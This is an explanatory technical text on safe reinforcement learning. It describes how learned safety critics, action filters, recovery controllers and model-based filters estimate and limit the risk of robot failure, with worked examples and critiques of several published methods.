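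These costs don't measure the probability of failure, because a controller that incurs a cost of 25 on every run has the same average as one that incurs 250 on one run in ten and nothing on the rest. To limit discounted risk instead, a designer would end each run at the first failure and replace the cost with γ^T. Most runs of a good controller would then contain no failure. *CSPO* acknowledges that its correction relies on accurate estimates of how the cost responds to the weights, and that these estimates can become noisy when costs are sparse.

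## Learning the risk from data

Penalties and budgets both require the discounted risk, which nobody can calculate for most real machines. Averaging γ^T over many runs of the controller gives an estimate, but only for the states where the runs start. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the discounted risk for any state and action, and it can be trained on single steps instead of whole runs.

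### A risk for each action

Let Q(s, a) be the discounted risk if the system takes action a in state s and then follows a given controller. As with ρ, the risk is 1 in a failure state and otherwise γ times the average risk one step later:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is the failure signal, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the controller takes there. A program can use Q to compare actions without information about where each one leads, which it would need if it had only ρ.

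Take a chain of four states in which the system always moves from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and state 4 is the failure. Set γ = 0.9, start with an estimate of 0 everywhere, and apply the relation to all four states at once, using the estimates from the row above:

| Pass | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
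| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fifth pass changes nothing, and the estimates equal γ^T. Each pass carries the news of the failure back by one state.

A program that learns while the system runs has the same delay. If it updates each state's estimate once per run, as the system passes through that state, the estimate for state 1 stays at 0 until the fourth run. If a failure came 100 steps after the decision that caused it, the program would need about 100 crashes before the estimate at that decision changed. Programs therefore store their experience and go over it repeatedly, so that one crash can correct the estimates for many earlier states.

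A real machine has too many states for a table, so a neural network usually represents Q. For each stored step, the program computes a target

y = c + (1 − c)·γ·Q̄(s′, a′)

and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². Q̄ is an older copy of the network that changes slowly, which keeps the targets from shifting at every update. The average over many stored steps takes the place of the expectation. For the shelf robot whose move towards the ledge sticks once in 100 times, the target for that move is 0.729 on 1 per cent of the stored steps and 0 on the others, and the estimate settles at 0.00729, the risk found earlier.

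### Rejecting risky actions

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) learned a separate risk estimate. In 2020, several groups used neural-network critics to reduce failures during training. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic to reject actions before the robot takes them.

In SQRL, the robot first practises an easy version of a task where failures are acceptable, and the critic learns from those failures. The robot then learns a harder version, using the critic to filter its actions. At each step, the program draws several candidate actions from the controller, discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold ε (0.1 by default), and picks one of the rest according to the probabilities the controller assigns them. If every candidate's estimated risk is above the threshold, the program takes the one with the lowest estimate.

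The critic's estimate Q also enters the controller's training objective through the term ν·(ε − Q), where the weight ν works like the multiplier on a risk budget. This term steers the controller towards actions that the filter would accept.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1 per cent of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. In the third task, a robotic hand learned to turn a cube. It dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but became better at turning it with the algorithm without a critic.

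As a designer would hope, the agent crossed the bridge when the threshold ε was 0.2 and took the long way round when it was 0.05.

SQRL's critic gives little weight to failures more than a few steps away, because its default discount factor is 0.7, although runs last up to 500 steps. An action that leads to certain failure seven steps later has a risk of 0.7⁷ = 0.082, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows it. The filter rejects an action if certain failure follows six steps later, since the risk is then 0.118. It therefore helps only if the robot can still avoid a fall when it is six steps away.

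The paper proves that the filter keeps the discounted risk below ε, but only under three strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, the practice data must cover every state and action that comes up later, and every state outside the failure set must have an action that can lead to another state outside that set. The shelf example violates the last assumption because every action in the lower air cell leads to the floor.

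### Handing over to a recovery controller

Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task controller to maximise the reward without regard to safety, and a recovery controller solely to minimise the critic's risk estimate. When the task controller proposes an action with an estimated risk above the threshold, the recovery controller acts instead.

When the recovery controller overrides the task controller, the program stores the outcome under the action that the task controller proposed. For example, if the task controller proposes driving off the ledge and the recovery controller drives the robot inwards, the task controller learns that trying to drive off the ledge moves the robot inwards. If the program stored the step under the action that the robot took, the task controller would learn nothing about its own proposal and might repeat it forever. Without this relabelling, the method rarely completed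 its task.

Before the robot starts learning, the critic trains on recorded examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these examples by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Skipping this initial training did much more harm than switching off the critic's later updates. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000.

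The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. On six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, this ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images, it was three times as high, over three runs.

Most of the competing methods, including SQRL, used the same critic, prepared in the same way. The comparison therefore tests how to use a critic more than how to train one, and it suggests that handing over control works better than mixing safety into the task controller's objective. But the winning method's developers ran the comparison, and they tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for their own method, then used the same values for the others. The type of recovery controller also mattered on the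 two block-lifting tasks, where one that planned ahead with a learned model did well and one without a model did much worse.

In most tasks, the recovery controller was already active when a violation happened. The critic's estimate had crossed the threshold and triggered a handover, but the recovery controller couldn't prevent the violation.

### Why the estimates are wrong

Failures are rare in the cases where safety matters most. If a controller has a risk of 0.001 and its failures come early, estimating that risk with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100,000 runs. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn to be safe, but has to behave unsafely to produce them. The method therefore trains the critic on records from machines with different dynamics, then adapts it with 10 to 100 times less data from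 the new machine. On simulated tasks, this cut violations by up to half.

The training target adds its own errors because it contains another estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. Suppose the true risk is 0 everywhere, but each update leaves the network too high by a small amount b. The estimate then settles where Q = γQ + b, which gives

Q = b/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 per update grows to 0.01.

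With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 is enough to hide any failure more than about 458 steps away, because 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is about 0.01. For a flight controller that updates 200 times a second, that is 2.3 seconds. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the range only to about 2,300 steps, because the same b then produces an error of 0.1. If the error stayed at 0.01, the range would be about 4,600 steps.

A critic also estimates risk for one particular controller, because the risk of an action depends on what the controller does next. Suppose the system in the four-state chain can wait in state 1. If the controller always moves on after waiting once, waiting has a risk of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If it waits forever, the risk is 0.

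Srinivasan and colleagues point out that data from early, almost random controllers makes a critic overestimate risk, because careful actions in that data often precede reckless ones. They therefore train the critic mostly on recent runs with the filter switched on. Their proof assumes that the critic estimates the filtered controller's risk. But their program takes the next action a′ in the target from the unfiltered controller, because the critic otherwise rejected most actions early in training.

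Luo and colleagues see an advantage in starting with a pessimistic critic. Their records consist largely of violations, so the critic's risk estimates are high at first and fall as data from the new controller comes in.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a gamble causes failure on the next step with probability 0.1, and the critic's estimates assume that a cautious controller, which never gambles, chooses every later action. At γ = 0.99, the gamble has an estimated risk of 0.099, so a threshold of 0.1 allows it every time. A task controller that gambles at every step fails after ten steps on average. By the formula for a constant chance of failure, its discounted risk is 0.91, about nine times the threshold.

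Training the critic on the filtered controller doesn't fully solve this. The critic would learn that each gamble is followed by more, so its risk estimate would rise and the filter would reject them. But once the filter blocks the later gambles, a single gamble again has a risk of only 0.099, so the filter lets it through. The proof for SQRL avoids such cases by assuming that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above ε.

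### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A program that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk the critic has underestimated, even if the critic's errors are random. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.1, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.054. An underestimate may cause a crash, whereas an overestimate may only block a useful action.

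Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore make the critic overestimate the risk. They add a term to the squared error:

α·(average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current controller's actions)

Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions that the current controller favours and lowers them for actions that are common in the data. For a table of values, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the shift is. If an action makes up a share β of the recorded actions in a state and the controller now takes it with probability π, the estimate becomes

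Q = y + α·(π/β − 1)

For example, suppose α = 0.01 and there are two actions. The controller now chooses the unfamiliar action 60 per cent of the time, but that action makes up only 10 per cent of the data, so its risk estimate rises by 0.05. The estimate for the familiar action falls by about 0.006. Averaged over the controller's choices, the estimate is too high by 0.028. This average error can never be negative, although the estimate for an individual action can still be too low.

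The program rejects actions above a threshold, much like SQRL, and also limits the estimated risk when it updates the controller. The threshold depends on how the last round went:

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − failure rate in the last round)

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per run. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. A neural network is unlikely to estimate risk that precisely, so the filter may depend more on which action has the lowest estimate than on the threshold. If the failure rate in the last round exceeded χ, the threshold is negative and the program takes the action with the lowest estimate among up to 100 sampled actions.

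Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block with a robot arm and walking with a four-legged robot, over four random seeds. With χ = 0.03, it reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better task reward. One of those methods used several critics to account for uncertainty instead of deliberately overestimating the risk. That method also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

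The task reward rose more slowly with stricter limits. That comparison varies χ rather than α, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overestimating risk. But overestimation can also slow learning, because if the filter rejects a safe action whose estimated risk is too high, the robot collects no new data on that action, and the estimate may stay too high.

Even with χ = 0, the robots failed quite often at the start because the critic was still inaccurate. Failure rates fell below the limit after about 500 runs. The paper also proves an upper bound on the failure probability of each new controller, and a larger overestimate lowers this bound. But the bound includes a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on how much a controller may change per update, that term is about 1,400 times the largest change in risk that the new controller causes in any state. The bound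 is therefore of little use unless those changes are tiny.

### Using a differential equation

A critic could learn from fewer failures if it had information about how the risks in neighbouring states are related. Hoshino and Nakahira use a differential equation to provide this information. They estimate the highest probability that any controller can achieve of staying safe until a fixed deadline, without discounting.

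The survival probability is the average of a product, with a factor of 1 for each safe step and 0 for each failed one, but reinforcement learning works with sums. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the chance of surviving each step then depends on having survived all the earlier ones, not just on the current state. The solution is to add a countdown to the state and end the run at failure or when the countdown expires. The reward is 1 at the last step of the countdown if the system is still safe, and 0 otherwise. The rewards sum to 1 for a run that survives and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average sum is the survival probability.

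A robot that drives off the ledge and hits the floor at step 3 earns 1 if the countdown starts at two steps and 0 if it starts at three. But a reward that comes only at the end of a run gives the program little to learn from, which is where the equation comes in. For the robot beside a drop, with drift μ and jitter σ², the probability Ψ of surviving for another h seconds at distance x from the edge satisfies

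∂Ψ/∂h = μ·∂Ψ/∂x + (σ²/2)·∂²Ψ/∂x²

The boundary conditions are Ψ = 1 when no time is left and Ψ = 0 at the edge. The equation resembles the earlier one for discounted risk, but with a time derivative in place of the term ρ/τ. For a robot without drift, one metre from the edge and with σ² = 0.1, it gives a 68 per cent chance of surviving for 10 seconds.

Training penalises the network for violating the equation as well as for missing its usual targets. A program can check the equation at any state and deadline, including states too dangerous to visit and deadlines longer than any recorded run. Unlike an ordinary critic, this method requires the designer to know the drift and the noise. The proof also assumes that noise acts in every direction of the state. Many robot models don't meet this condition, because noise changes the speed directly but the position only through the speed.

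### Learning a filter inside a model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* lets most of the failures happen in a learned model instead of on the machine. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

1. Train a model of the system on all the data so far.
2. Train a safety filter using only simulated runs in the model.
3. Train the task controller with the filter switched on, both in the model and in the real environment.
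4. Add the new real data to the old and start again.

The model consists of seven neural networks that each predict the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar where the networks have seen plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the program relies on the model only where the differences are small. As before, the filter receives a reward of 1 per safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, but leaving this region also counts as failure. As data accumulates, the region grows and the filter can allow more actions.

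The filter draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions. If the task controller proposes an action on the forbidden side, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. When the only action is a push between −1 and 1, a single nonzero number u in the same range describes the boundary. A positive u permits pushes of at least 2u − 1, and a negative u permits pushes of at most 1 − 2|u|. With u = 0.4, for example, a proposed push of −0.7 becomes −0.2. The filter permits more as u gets closer to 0, so training includes a small penalty on the size of u to stop the filter from forbidding too much.

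An earlier method, DH-RL, learned the direction and position of the boundary as separate numbers. Many combinations of those numbers describe the same boundary, and some boundaries miss the range of actions altogether. Dyna-SAuR failed to learn a reliable filter when it used this older description. Failures also increased when Dyna-SAuR ran without the extra simulated runs that start from states shortly before earlier failures.

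The experiments tested the method on two simulated machines, with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, the cart has to reach a point 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ends at 4.8, without letting the pole lean more than about 24 degrees. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors has to move forward while keeping its height and lean within limits. The height limit requires planning, because a robot that jumps too hard can't correct this in the air.

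| Method | How it handles safety | Task performance compared with Dyna-SAuR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier on the cost | Worse on CartPole, similar on Walker |
| DH-RL | Learns a filter by direct trial and error | Worse on CartPole, no better on Walker |
| Infoprop-Dyna | No safety mechanism | Better on both |

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of these methods. On CartPole, it failed at most once per seed. Much of the difference is probably because the other methods have to fail in the real environment to learn what causes failure. Changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on CartPole.

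The method depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports testing this on CartPole, using two slices through the state space in the first five rounds. Every prediction in the trusted region was within 0.01 of the true next state, and the model was also accurate well beyond that region. This is good evidence that the model can predict single steps on a simple machine, but small errors can add up over a long simulated run, and Walker's contacts with the ground are harder to predict.

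The procedure does not prove that a finished filter is safe. Filter training stops when the average length of simulated runs stops increasing. The lower bound on the expected time to failure holds for the filter's true value, not for the network's estimate of it. At γ = 0.99, the values range from −100 to 100, and an error of 2 corresponds to an error of 0.01 in the discounted risk. An error of that size can hide failures more than about 458 steps away, and the test runs last at most 500 steps.

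The trusted region grew less on Walker than on CartPole, and the return on Walker soon stopped improving. The researchers name exploration in large state spaces as a limitation. Each Walker run also took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, partly because the program retrains the filter and the controller from scratch in every round. The flat boundary is exact only for systems where the action enters the dynamics linearly.

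The largest practical obstacle is collecting enough data to build Dyna-SAuR's first model, which took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. The data came from a controller that could already keep the machine upright, run without safety limits and with added noise and a completely random action at every second step. The failure counts exclude this phase for both Dyna-SAuR and its competitors. A real robot taking 100 steps a second would need about 11 hours of half-random movement to collect 4 million steps, with no filter to protect it.
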